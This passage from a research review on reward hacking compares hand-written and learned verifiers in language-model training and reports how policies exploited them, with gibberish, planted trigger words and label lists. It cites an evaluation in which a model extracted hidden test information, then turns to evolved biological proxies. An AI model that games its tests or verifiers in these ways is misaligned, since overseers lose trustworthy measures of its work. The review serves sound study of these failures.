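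An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests that a more capable policy may hack less because it can earn enough reward by solving problems properly. Some models turned from hacking to solving problems properly, then went back to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them properly, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got fewer right, still went back to hacking. Both models returned to hacking sooner when fewer correct solutions were allowed to contribute to each training step. Since hacking could rise again after falling, a rise followed by a fall does not describe every case.

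Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar effect of difficulty in models that had already been trained. They planted shortcuts in text games, such as a file containing the solution, and recorded when a model used one. Most models used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. But a model's general ability did not predict much about how often it used them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3 percent of the games it played without cheating and Gemma 4 31B only 39.6 percent, yet they used shortcuts at nearly the same rate, 9.5 and 9.0 percent. The rate also varied with the type of shortcut. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 percent of runs but tampered with the opponent's input in only 5.7 percent.

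*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, across 16 combinations of policy and judge, larger policies and larger judges were both associated with higher scores on a more trusted measure. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues, who also found that larger policies score higher overall. A higher peak score doesn't show how far the policy's score falls after the peak.

### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

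Any graph of cheating against capability needs a measure of capability that cheating does not affect. A June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how difficult it has become to get one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person.

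The model cheated on some tasks. On one, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and on another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Counting these attempts as failures, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes the model's software and research abilities are not far beyond the state of the art.

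The scoring rule alone could create a trend between capability and cheating. If evaluators count cheating as success, models that cheat more will look more capable, and capability will seem to cause cheating. Counting it as failure would make the same models look weaker, so capability would seem to prevent cheating. *SpecBench* partly avoids this problem by measuring capability with MMLU, a separate test of general knowledge, but MMLU is only a rough guide to coding ability.

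The 2022 formulas describe smooth curves, which may not hold for models like GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the report, this model looked for ways around its tests, which is close to the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues thought their own policies were too weak to attempt.

### Why the curves can't isolate the source

The three original experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

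| | Gao and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Karwowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the proxy | Fitted to a larger model's judgments | Written by people | Drawn at random |
| Task | Responding to written prompts | Traffic, COVID, insulin, Riverraid | Small abstract problems |
| Optimizer | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Exact calculation |
| What increases | Distance from the starting policy | Mainly policy size | Strength of preference for reward |
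| Course of the true reward | Smooth rise and fall | Fell in five of nine cases, four abruptly | Rose and fell in 19.3 percent of experiments |

This table does not establish that learned proxies fail smoothly and hand-written ones abruptly. Gao and colleagues averaged the gold score over many prompts, so sudden changes in the policy's responses to individual prompts could happen at different times and still produce a smooth average. In the highway experiment, a car on the ramp either merges or stays where it is, so a change of policy is more likely to appear as a jump. The two experiments also have different horizontal axes, and Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes in each comparison, too few to reveal a threshold like the one on the highway.

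There is no common unit of optimization pressure that would put these axes on one scale. Even within one experiment, reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. But a point on one proxy may not represent the same amount of optimization as a point on another, and there is no obvious way to convert points on either proxy into parameters or training steps.

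The choice of optimizer can change the outcome even when the proxy stays the same. A stress test in the multimodal experiments used three reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies on a reward that gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and at most 1 for anything else. At 2 billion parameters, DAPO led to hacking in 67.2 percent of responses, about as many as RLOO and far more than GRPO, which stayed between 48 and 53 percent at every size tested. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO had the lowest rate of the three, 45.5 percent. If a study used one algorithm with a learned proxy and another with a hand-written proxy, someone could easily mistake a difference between the algorithms for an effect of the proxy's source.

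Researchers also define failure differently. Karwowski and colleagues count any fall from the peak. Liu and colleagues count reward hacking only when the policy ends up with less true reward than a reference policy. Suppose a best-of-n curve peaks at 6 nats, or about 1,100 samples. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score falls back to its starting level at 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion samples. If the reference is the starting policy, a policy between those points has failed by the first definition but not by the second.

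The multimodal study comes closer to a comparison of sources. On safety questions, checking visual evidence with a written rule that matched keywords raised the hacking rate from 25.5 to 27.7 percent. On questions about charts, the rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent when a large model judged whether the response fitted the image. The researchers attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, but the task changed too. Running both checks on the same questions would separate the two effects.

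## Hand-written and learned verifiers tested on the same tasks

Mathematics is convenient for comparing verifiers because most questions have one correct answer, and either a program or a language model can check a response against it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model with different verifiers, using the same questions and reinforcement learning algorithm. This comes much closer to isolating the effect of the proxy's source than comparing learned rewards for chatbots with hand-written rewards for simulated cars.

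The hand-written verifiers were three widely used programs that apply rules to check whether a model's final answer matches the answer key. The learned verifiers were language models that judge whether the two answers are equivalent.

### Accuracy on fixed answers

Huang and colleagues first ran a test that involved no model training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label each response as right or wrong. Two people who labelled a sample of 1,000 examples agreed closely with GPT-4o.

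A verifier's *precision* is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. On responses from a strong reasoning model, all three programs had a precision of about 99 percent or more, but their recall was lower. The simplest program, which mostly compares strings of characters, missed about 14 percent of correct answers. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, missed 7 to 8 percent.

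The programs missed correct answers because nobody can list every way of writing the same thing. In one example, the answer key gives an angle as π/4 and the model answers 45°. The problem was worse with stronger reasoning models because they solve harder questions, whose answers are more often in forms that the rules don't cover. On general science questions, the programs missed between 42 and 65 percent of correct answers.

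The learned verifiers then judged only the answers that one of the programs had not accepted. An off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised 49 percent of the correct answers among them, with a precision of 68 percent. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, its recall rose to 62 percent and its precision to 73 percent, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the fine-tuned version.

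### The same verifiers in training

In the combined setup used for training, the program checked each answer and the learned verifier rechecked only those the program rejected. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 41.0 percent on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Training with the program alone raised this to 55.0 percent, and adding the off-the-shelf learned verifier raised it to 57.3 percent. More training did not close the gap, so the program's rejection of correct answers had a lasting effect on performance.

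With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward surged after about 450 steps. The oracle reward, which Huang and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o, diverged from the training reward and then fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish, and the verifier accepted both. The best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6 percent.

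They also attacked the learned verifiers directly with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 questions. The table gives the accuracy of each combined system on one dataset and how often two of these attacks fooled its learned verifier.

| Verifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Fooled by empty symbols (%) | Fooled by misleading openings (%) | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
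| Program alone | 99.5 | 93.5 | – | – | No |
| Program and off-the-shelf model | 98.6 | 96.8 | 23.6 | 21.7 | No |
| Program and fine-tuned model | 98.3 | 97.3 | 29.5 | 35.0 | Yes |
| Program and xVerify-3B | 99.2 | 97.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The three combined systems have almost the same precision and recall, but only one of them led to collapse. A system's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how it will judge answers that no ordinary model would give.

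xVerify-3B is a *discriminative* verifier, which outputs a verdict directly. The other two learned verifiers are *generative* and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer this reasoning, and that training a model only to separate right from wrong makes it less sensitive to irrelevant text. In the run with xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward. People fitted all three learned verifiers to data, so the word "learned" cannot explain why one failed and another did not.

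Susceptibility to attack does not fully explain it either. Gibberish fooled the off-the-shelf model 20.8 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one 10.6 percent, yet the policy used gibberish against the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf model. But the same starting model did exploit the fine-tuned verifier, so weakness can't be the whole reason. Unlike the off-the-shelf model, the fine-tuned verifier was also given the original question. Chance may have contributed too, since there was one reported run per verifier on each dataset.

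The pattern recurred on two other datasets. On a second mathematics dataset, training with the program alone reached 58.7 percent, and adding the fine-tuned verifier lowered this to 55.5 percent. On science questions, the fine-tuned verifier left the policy at 35.9 percent, slightly below the 36.4 percent it started with. However, a different fine-tuned generative verifier, general-verifier, gave the best result on both datasets, with 60.6 percent in mathematics and 45.0 percent on science questions.

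Because the design combines the two verifiers, these runs provide limited evidence about how a verifier's source affects its failures. The learned verifier sees only answers the program has rejected, so it can accept some of those but can't reject anything the program has accepted. Adding it can therefore only remove false negatives or create false positives. The runs test a learned verifier as a supplement to rules, and the results may differ when it replaces them.

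### Replacing the rules altogether

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer through its screen, on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and an operating system. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark with hand-written rules that check the computer's state to determine whether the model has succeeded. They trained models with these rules as the reward, and separately with three learned judges that take screenshots as input: CUAJudge, OS-Themis and their own SeekJudge.

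During each run they also applied the OSWorld rules to every attempt, as an oracle reward. These are the results for one of the two starting models, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the three kinds of task:

| Reward | Rise in passes by that reward (points) | Rise in passes by the rules (points) | Success on test tasks (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 30.2 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 31.6 |
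| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 25.6 |

The three learned judges behaved differently. CUAJudge was too lenient, and most of the improvement it measured did not appear under the rules' scoring. OS-Themis was too strict, with a pass rate that started 16.9 points below that of the rules and ended 13.9 points below. The policies trained on these two judges both finished about 5 points behind the policy trained on the rules.

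Across both starting models, SeekJudge beat the rules by 3.3 points on test tasks, with a standard error of 1.15. This result calls for some caution because Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge, and each kind of task had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. They also calibrated SeekJudge's reward on about 1,000 attempts that the rules had labelled, so the reward comes partly from the rules. When they repeated the training without that calibration in one setting, SeekJudge still led by 6.1 points.

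SeekJudge also gives graded scores, which could have made learning easier, while the rules give only pass or fail. When Wan and colleagues reduced SeekJudge's scores to pass or fail in the same setting, it still led the rules by 5.5 points.

The rules used as ground truth are sometimes wrong. On a different benchmark, Wan and colleagues found 71 attempts on which the rules and a strong language model disagreed. A person who judged these attempts without knowing the source of each verdict agreed with the model on 48. The table counts any attempt that exploits a flaw in the rules as a success, so the gap for the rule-based reward is zero by construction.

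Hand-written rules also made different errors in computer use than in mathematics, where they almost never accepted a wrong answer. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with human labels, they had a recall of 55.9 percent and a precision of 83.8 percent, which means that about one in six of the attempts they accepted had failed.

The robotics evidence compares only learned rewards. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots starting from random behaviour, using a model's estimate of task progress from video as the only reward. Robots rewarded by their own model, SOLE-R1, reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 provided the reward and 5 when Gemini did.

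GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed because the robots exploited them. A robot might block the camera's view of an object, and the model would count the object as lifted. When SOLE-R1 failed, it more often detected the robot's failure but gave rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted each model's failures by their main error. Reporting a success that had not happened accounted for 42 percent of the failures with GPT-5 and 9 percent with SOLE-R1. Missing a brief event, such as a button press, accounted for 14 percent with GPT-5 and 34 percent with SOLE-R1.

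They then retrained SOLE-R1 with parts of its training removed. It gave weaker signals when trained without written reasoning. Removing realistic examples of failed attempts led robots to exploit it far more, by hovering near an object or lining it up with its target. This supports one part of the source view, which expects a fitted model to err where its data are thin. A model trained almost entirely on successes may well score an attempt as successful when it only looks that way. But predicting this error requires knowing what the data left out, not just that the verifier was learned.

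### Random errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and draw a distinction that helps to explain these results. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on another property of the response, such as a keyword or a format. Only systematic errors can be exploitable.

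Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, both at random. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these studies, compares each response's reward with the average reward for a group of responses to the same question, so a reward that every response receives cancels out. Only the difference $J$ guides learning. If $J$ is positive, the policy should still learn, but more slowly. If it is zero, the reward carries no information, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

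Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. If all these errors were random, the language model would still be usable for training, but learning would be slower.

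Experiments with random errors mostly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But the type of error also matters when $J$ is the same. In an experiment on writing code, with $J$ held at 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With a limited training budget, random errors can also leave the policy permanently worse than one trained on clean rewards.

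### Errors that a policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested systematic errors by planting them in a reliable rule-based checker for arithmetic tasks, so they knew exactly what was wrong with the proxy. Gupta and Joshi summarise the paper.

One planted error made the checker accept wrong responses that contained the word "python". Accuracy was 85.6 percent with the clean checker and 0.6 percent with the one containing this error. Another error made the checker accept wrong responses that opened with "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. In another version, the trigger worked only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it.

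The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start, multiplied by how much more reward a response with the trigger earned. A trigger that works half the time may therefore be harmless. In a simplified case, the policy answers correctly 60 percent of the time, so an ordinary response earns 0.6 on average, and writing the trigger makes the answer wrong. If the trigger always works, a response that contains it earns 1, and training reinforces the trigger. If it works half the time, the response earns 0.5 on average, and training discourages it.

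The amount of sampling determines which triggers are frequent enough. Huang and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 1,024 questions at every step. A trigger that appears in one response in 1,000 would turn up about eight times per step, and one that appears in one response in a million would turn up about once every 122 steps.

The difference between collapse and levelling off may have a similar explanation. A policy can open with "Certainly" and still solve the problem. Once every response opens that way, the checker accepts all of them, comparing responses within a group gives no training signal, and the policy stops improving. If responses with "python" tended to abandon the problem, training would have pushed accuracy towards zero.

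A policy can also learn to avoid false negatives. In one experiment, when the checker rejected responses in English, the policy began to answer in Chinese.

Experimenters have planted errors in a learned judge as well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whose policies exploited six of eight planted biases, the reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

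where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is a language model's score for the response (not the $J$ above), and $b$ is 1 if the response shows the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The experimenters set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Depending on the run, the bonus went to particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself or a rigid layout.

Exploitation of the six biases began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain this, the experimenters looked at the first 60 steps and calculated an *odds ratio*, the odds that a successful response showed the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good responses. These are the results on the instruction-following dataset:

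| Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---:|---:|
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Rigid layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Biases with higher ratios also appeared first on the health dataset. This is likely because training for quality also makes any feature that good responses happen to share more common, which creates more opportunities for the policy to be rewarded for that feature. There are only six cases, and the association doesn't prove this explanation.

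Once a policy had found a bias, the policy's ability to produce the feature affected how fast the bias spread. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the rigid layout in 66 percent of attempts and each of the others in at least 95 percent. The layout was also the only exploited bias that did not spread rapidly.

Self-praise was the slowest bias to take hold on the instruction-following dataset, but it lowered scores on a separate instruction-following test the most, from 33.3 percent after clean training to 23.7 percent. All of these runs used the same judge, bonus and starting model, so the source of the proxy objective cannot explain any of the differences between them.

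### Cases that separate source from error structure

Several studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey contradict the rule that hand-written verifiers reject too much and learned ones accept too much, though the mathematics results alone might suggest it.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff et al., 2026) used a hand-written checker for logic puzzles in which a model must find a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether a response put the right objects in a group. If the rule was that red objects belong to the group, and objects 2, 5 and 7 were red, a model could pass by listing those three without finding any rule. One trained model did this on up to 74 percent of hard puzzles. In training, the checker's reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250.

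Hand-written tests of code also accept wrong solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests in 28.5 percent of a sample of real programming tasks. Language models then wrote new tests to repair the weak ones, but these were defective 61.9 percent of the time because they rejected the reference solution.

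The original tests were too lenient and the model-written ones too strict, but it is unclear from this case whether the author or the purpose of the tests caused the difference, because both changed. The models were writing tests to exclude bad patches, and a person given the same instruction might also have made them too strict.

Learned verifiers can also be too strict. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri et al., 2026) tested AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong responses but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. The wrong responses were artificial, so the 2.0 percent figure may not hold for a policy's own mistakes.

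Finally, a verifier can accept wrong answers without the policy learning to exploit this. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accept many programs that a fuller set of tests rejects. When a policy trained on the original tests, its reward was 8.37 points higher, but its accuracy on separate problems was almost unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

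| Verifier | Source | Typical error | Did a policy exploit it in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics programs | Written by people | Rejects unfamiliar forms | No |
| Logic checker | Written by people | Accepts lists of labels | Yes |
| MBPP tests | Written by people | Accepts some faulty programs | No |
| Fine-tuned generative verifier | Fitted to data | Accepts symbols and gibberish | Yes |
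| OS-Themis | Fitted to data | Rejects successful attempts | Barely |

What the verifier checks is a better guide to the direction of error. The mathematics programs accept certain forms of an answer and reject everything else, so an unexpected answer usually fails. The logic checker and the code tests check for a consequence that a good solution would have, so an unexpected response passes if it has that consequence. Overlooking an equivalent form therefore causes false negatives in the mathematics programs, and overlooking a requirement causes false positives in the logic checker and the code tests.

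Supporters of the source view could fairly say that they predicted the omissions, but they predicted less about the direction of the errors, which has large practical consequences. False negatives in the mathematics programs lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' policy by about two points, whereas the "python" trigger eliminated almost all of the accuracy of Egashira and colleagues' policy.

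The decisive experiment would be to plant the same trigger, working equally often, in a hand-written checker and a learned judge for the same task. If training then went the same way with both, knowing the source would not help predict the failure once the error was known. Egashira and colleagues planted triggers in a hand-written checker for arithmetic, while the rubric experiments used triggers in a learned judge for instructions and health questions. Both found that the trigger's frequency and reward matter, but they differ in task as well as source, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the source.

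### What the survey concludes about builders

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its family. They add that the harm depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors.

They use "family" to mean how a verifier works, whether by comparing answers, running code or asking a model for a judgment. This is closer to a proxy's format than to its source. Who built the verifier is nearly what "source" means, so their conclusion partly supports the source view, though it appears to reject it. On this account, an engineer who knows only that a verifier is a set of unit tests would still learn something from finding out whether a person or a model wrote them.

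Support for that half of the conclusion is thin. In the clearest example, Rajan's model-written tests, the tests' author and purpose changed together. The claim about what a verifier checks has broader support, because it explains differences among hand-written verifiers. A 2026 audit in the survey found that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of the same correct rewritings. One set of rules accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

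The survey is a preprint by two independent researchers. They compare only the directions of effects, not their sizes, because the studies differ too much in models and budgets. They also note that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model and most of the tasks are mathematical.

Qwen models can improve under rewards that carry no information. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One suggested cause is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8 percent. A verifier may look harmless in such an experiment because the model would have improved under almost any reward.

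Other models may respond differently to the same errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when experimenters reversed the rewards on 30 percent of questions, although Qwen2.5-7B had tolerated 40 percent. In a study of policies that could overwrite their own tests, the experimenters first trained six models on examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others rarely or never cheated.

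## Evolved drives and goals acquired in training

Huang and colleagues could swap one verifier for another and retrain the same model, but nobody can run an equivalent experiment on hunger or fear. Evidence about evolved drives comes from field observation, physiology and simulation. On the source view, these drives should go wrong when conditions change, but on the opposing view this would be ordinary distribution shift, which can undermine any proxy.

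### How selection builds a drive

An animal that learns from experience needs some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) calls this a motivation system. Pain is an example, since many things that damage an animal also hurt, so the animal learns to avoid them. But nothing in the physical world marks a situation as pleasant or painful. An animal could learn what to enjoy only by applying some other standard of good and bad, which would need an origin too. To avoid an infinite regress, at least one motivation system must be inborn.

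Selection keeps inborn systems roughly accurate, because animals that enjoy harmful things tend to leave fewer descendants. However, it acts only on the behaviour that a drive produces, and only in situations that actually occur. Write $p(e)$ for how often an animal's ancestors met environment $e$, and $w(d,e)$ for the reproductive success there of an animal with drive $d$. Selection then favours drives with a high value of

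$$W(d) = \sum_e p(e)\,w(d,e).$$

If no ancestor ever met an environment, its $p(e)$ is zero, so a drive can be disastrously wrong there without lowering $W$.

Selection may favour a proxy over direct pursuit of the thing it stands for. Suppose an animal gains 1 unit from eating a sweet fruit that contains energy and loses 1 unit from eating an empty one. One animal eats anything sweet. Another detects the energy itself and skips the empty fruit, but its extra senses use 0.03 units per fruit. If 1 percent of sweet fruit is empty, the first animal averages 0.98 units and the second 0.96, so the taste for sweetness spreads. If the empty share later rises to 40 percent, the averages become 0.20 and 0.57. By then the whole population may have inherited the taste for sweetness, and replacing it would take many generations.

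### Three drives in new conditions

In what biologists call an evolutionary trap, a cue that once led animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones. Males of one Australian jewel beetle, for example, try to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which resemble females in colour and texture. This is about as close to pure distribution shift as a biological case can get, because the environment changed without anyone setting out to exploit the beetles, and the males follow the cue much as their ancestors did.

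Sweeteners are an exaggerated stimulus, and John and colleagues trace their effect to a single type of receptor, which responds to molecules that fit it. The receptor evolved to identify energy-dense sugars, so sweetness was a fair guide to nutritional value. Aspartame also fits the receptor and is about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugar, so sweetness no longer tracks energy. In this case, other people made the stimulus, and consumers seek it out.

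Many people who use aspartame choose it because it tastes sweet without adding many calories. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation*, in which people use the weakness of an evolved proxy to serve a goal of their own. The sweet taste receptor evolved to help find energy, and aspartame makes it fail at that, but someone who wants dessert without gaining weight gets what they want.

Addictive drugs act further along the same system. Many affect dopamine, a chemical messenger that John and colleagues describe as one of the brain's proxies for value. Dopamine has more to do with wanting than with enjoying. A burst of it accompanies an unexpected reward and helps the brain strengthen the patterns of activity that led to the reward. Those patterns then receive more attention and effort. Many drugs interfere with this signal directly, whether or not anything good has happened. The brain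 comes to overvalue whatever is connected with the drug. It also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and finds other activities less worthwhile.

Unlike the beetle's mistake, addiction grows with repetition, because each dose strengthens the habits that lead to the next one, a form of optimization pressure within a single life. New conditions also contribute. In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) argues that the dopamine system evolved where resources were limited, and that manufacturers now engineer products to amplify its signal. Sacco reports no new measurements, but points to how addiction can involve a seller as well as a user. Even together, these pressures don't determine who becomes addicted. John and colleagues note that childhood and adolescent experience affects the risk, and that most people consciously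 restrain such impulses every day.

### Failures without any outside change

Evolved proxies also fail when the environment hasn't changed. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. John and colleagues cite a 1920 observation of 18 newborn Virginia opossums that reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. A newborn's speed serves as a proxy for its quality, and the newborns have exceptionally strong forearms. A weak infant that puts most of its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that develops evenly.

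Something similar seems to have happened in pregnancy among primates and horses. The mother's body used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable, and embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it. Mothers came to require more of the signal, embryos came to produce more, and mutations made the embryos' hormone last longer in the blood. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a *proxy treadmill*. Biologists did not observe the individual steps but infer them from traces in the genomes of living species.

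In both cases another party exploits the proxy, as the rat farmers did in Hanoi. The new hormone came about because of the proxy, although one could also describe it as a change in the mother's environment. Predicting it would require knowing both that the mother's test had evolved and who gains by passing it.

| Case | Did outside conditions change? | Did another party exploit the proxy? | Did the animal itself seek the signal? |
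|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles and bottles | Yes | No | Only as its ancestors did |
| Artificial sweeteners | Yes | Manufacturers profit from it | Yes, often deliberately |
| Addictive drugs | Yes | Often | Yes, more with repeated use |
| Embryo hormones | No | Yes, the embryo | No |

All four proxies evolved, yet no two rows are the same.

### Can selection keep a proxy honest?

Evolved proxies may have one advantage over written ones. John and colleagues claim that a proxy can't diverge as far from its goal when selection also acts on the regulator that uses the proxy. A female bird that picks mates by a misleading signal should leave weaker offspring, so her preference should become rarer. A public institution can keep a bad performance measure for decades if it faces no comparable selection.

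Mating signals are a good test of this claim, and the results are mixed. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males. Biologists often consider the colour an honest signal because its pigments take resources to acquire or depend on the male's metabolism. However, some male fish make a different pigment that may take fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that intensify the colour without more pigment. Females can't always tell the difference. Selection on females has not eliminated these deceptive signals, but we can't infer from this how much they harm females.

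A preference can also persist after its signal has stopped being informative. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained how in 1930. Suppose 40 percent of a showy peacock's sons survive to breed, and each survivor leaves five offspring. Of a plain peacock's sons, 60 percent survive, but they attract few mates and leave only two offspring each. A peahen can then expect 2 grandchildren per son if she chooses the showy male and 1.2 if she chooses the plain one. Selection favours her preference for showy tails even though the tails make her sons less likely to survive.

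Natural selection still limits ornaments, since a male with an unmanageable tail dies before he can mate, but the limit may be loose. John and colleagues cite the ornithologist Richard Prum, who describes ornaments so extravagant that they may raise a species' risk of extinction. A poor signal may also last because the female would lose more by getting better information than she would gain from it. John and colleagues offer their account of how natural selection restrains mating signals as an initial idea that needs much more research.

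The claim is plausible in a narrower form. Over many generations, selection limits how far a signal can diverge from the chooser's reproductive success. Selection does not necessarily protect the health of her offspring or the survival of her species, and it does little for an animal whose environment changed in the last century.

### Rewards that evolved in a simulation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let simulated creatures inherit the standard by which they learned. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this simulation and describe it in detail. The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. An action network chooses its movements and changes with experience, while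 an evaluation network rates its situation and stays fixed for life. The agent learns from the change in that rating,

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent senses at step $t$ and $E$ is the evaluation network. If the rating rises, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just taken. No experimenter decides which situations deserve a high rating. Agents with useful ratings tend to live longer and leave more offspring, which inherit the networks with mutations.

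Ackley and Littman found that populations did better with both learning and evolution than with either alone. They also followed one successful population until it died out. It survived for a long time partly because of the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that earlier generations had to learn becomes inborn. They link its extinction to *shielding*, in which one part of an agent's makeup hides another part's defects from selection. For example, an agent born with good reflexes might live long enough to breed even if its evaluation network were badly wrong. Such a defect could then spread through the population until the reflexes no longer made up for it.

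The original paper included no statistical tests and left many settings unspecified. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each type of agent, and each trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. These are the average survival times in steps:

| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---:|---:|
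| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Learning and evolution together did best in both columns, as Ackley and Littman had found. But with neural networks, adding evolution to learning gained only about 61 steps, while replacing the networks with rule lists gained about 202. Neural agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that wandered at random, which lasted 864 steps. In runs of this length, the format of an agent's controller mattered more than whether it inherited anything. Longer runs might have given selection more influence.

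We can't tell from survival times whether the evolved ratings tracked fitness. Batali and Grundy investigated this in their own simulations. They point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. These two quantities decide which agents die and which reproduce, so the network's task was fairly simple. Batali and Grundy gave their agents no such inputs. In one of their worlds, each situation is a string of four binary digits, and each action flips one digit. Fitness is +1 for a situation with two ones, 0 for fewer, and −1 for more.

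When evolution succeeded, the motivation systems judged fitness fairly accurately, but they also had systematic distortions that often improved behaviour. A distortion could help by rewarding an agent for getting closer to a fitter situation. For example, the situations 0000 and 0001 both have a fitness of 0, but an agent in 0001 needs only one flip to reach a situation worth +1. A system that inaccurately rates 0001 above 0000 rewards the agent for moving from 0000 to 0001.

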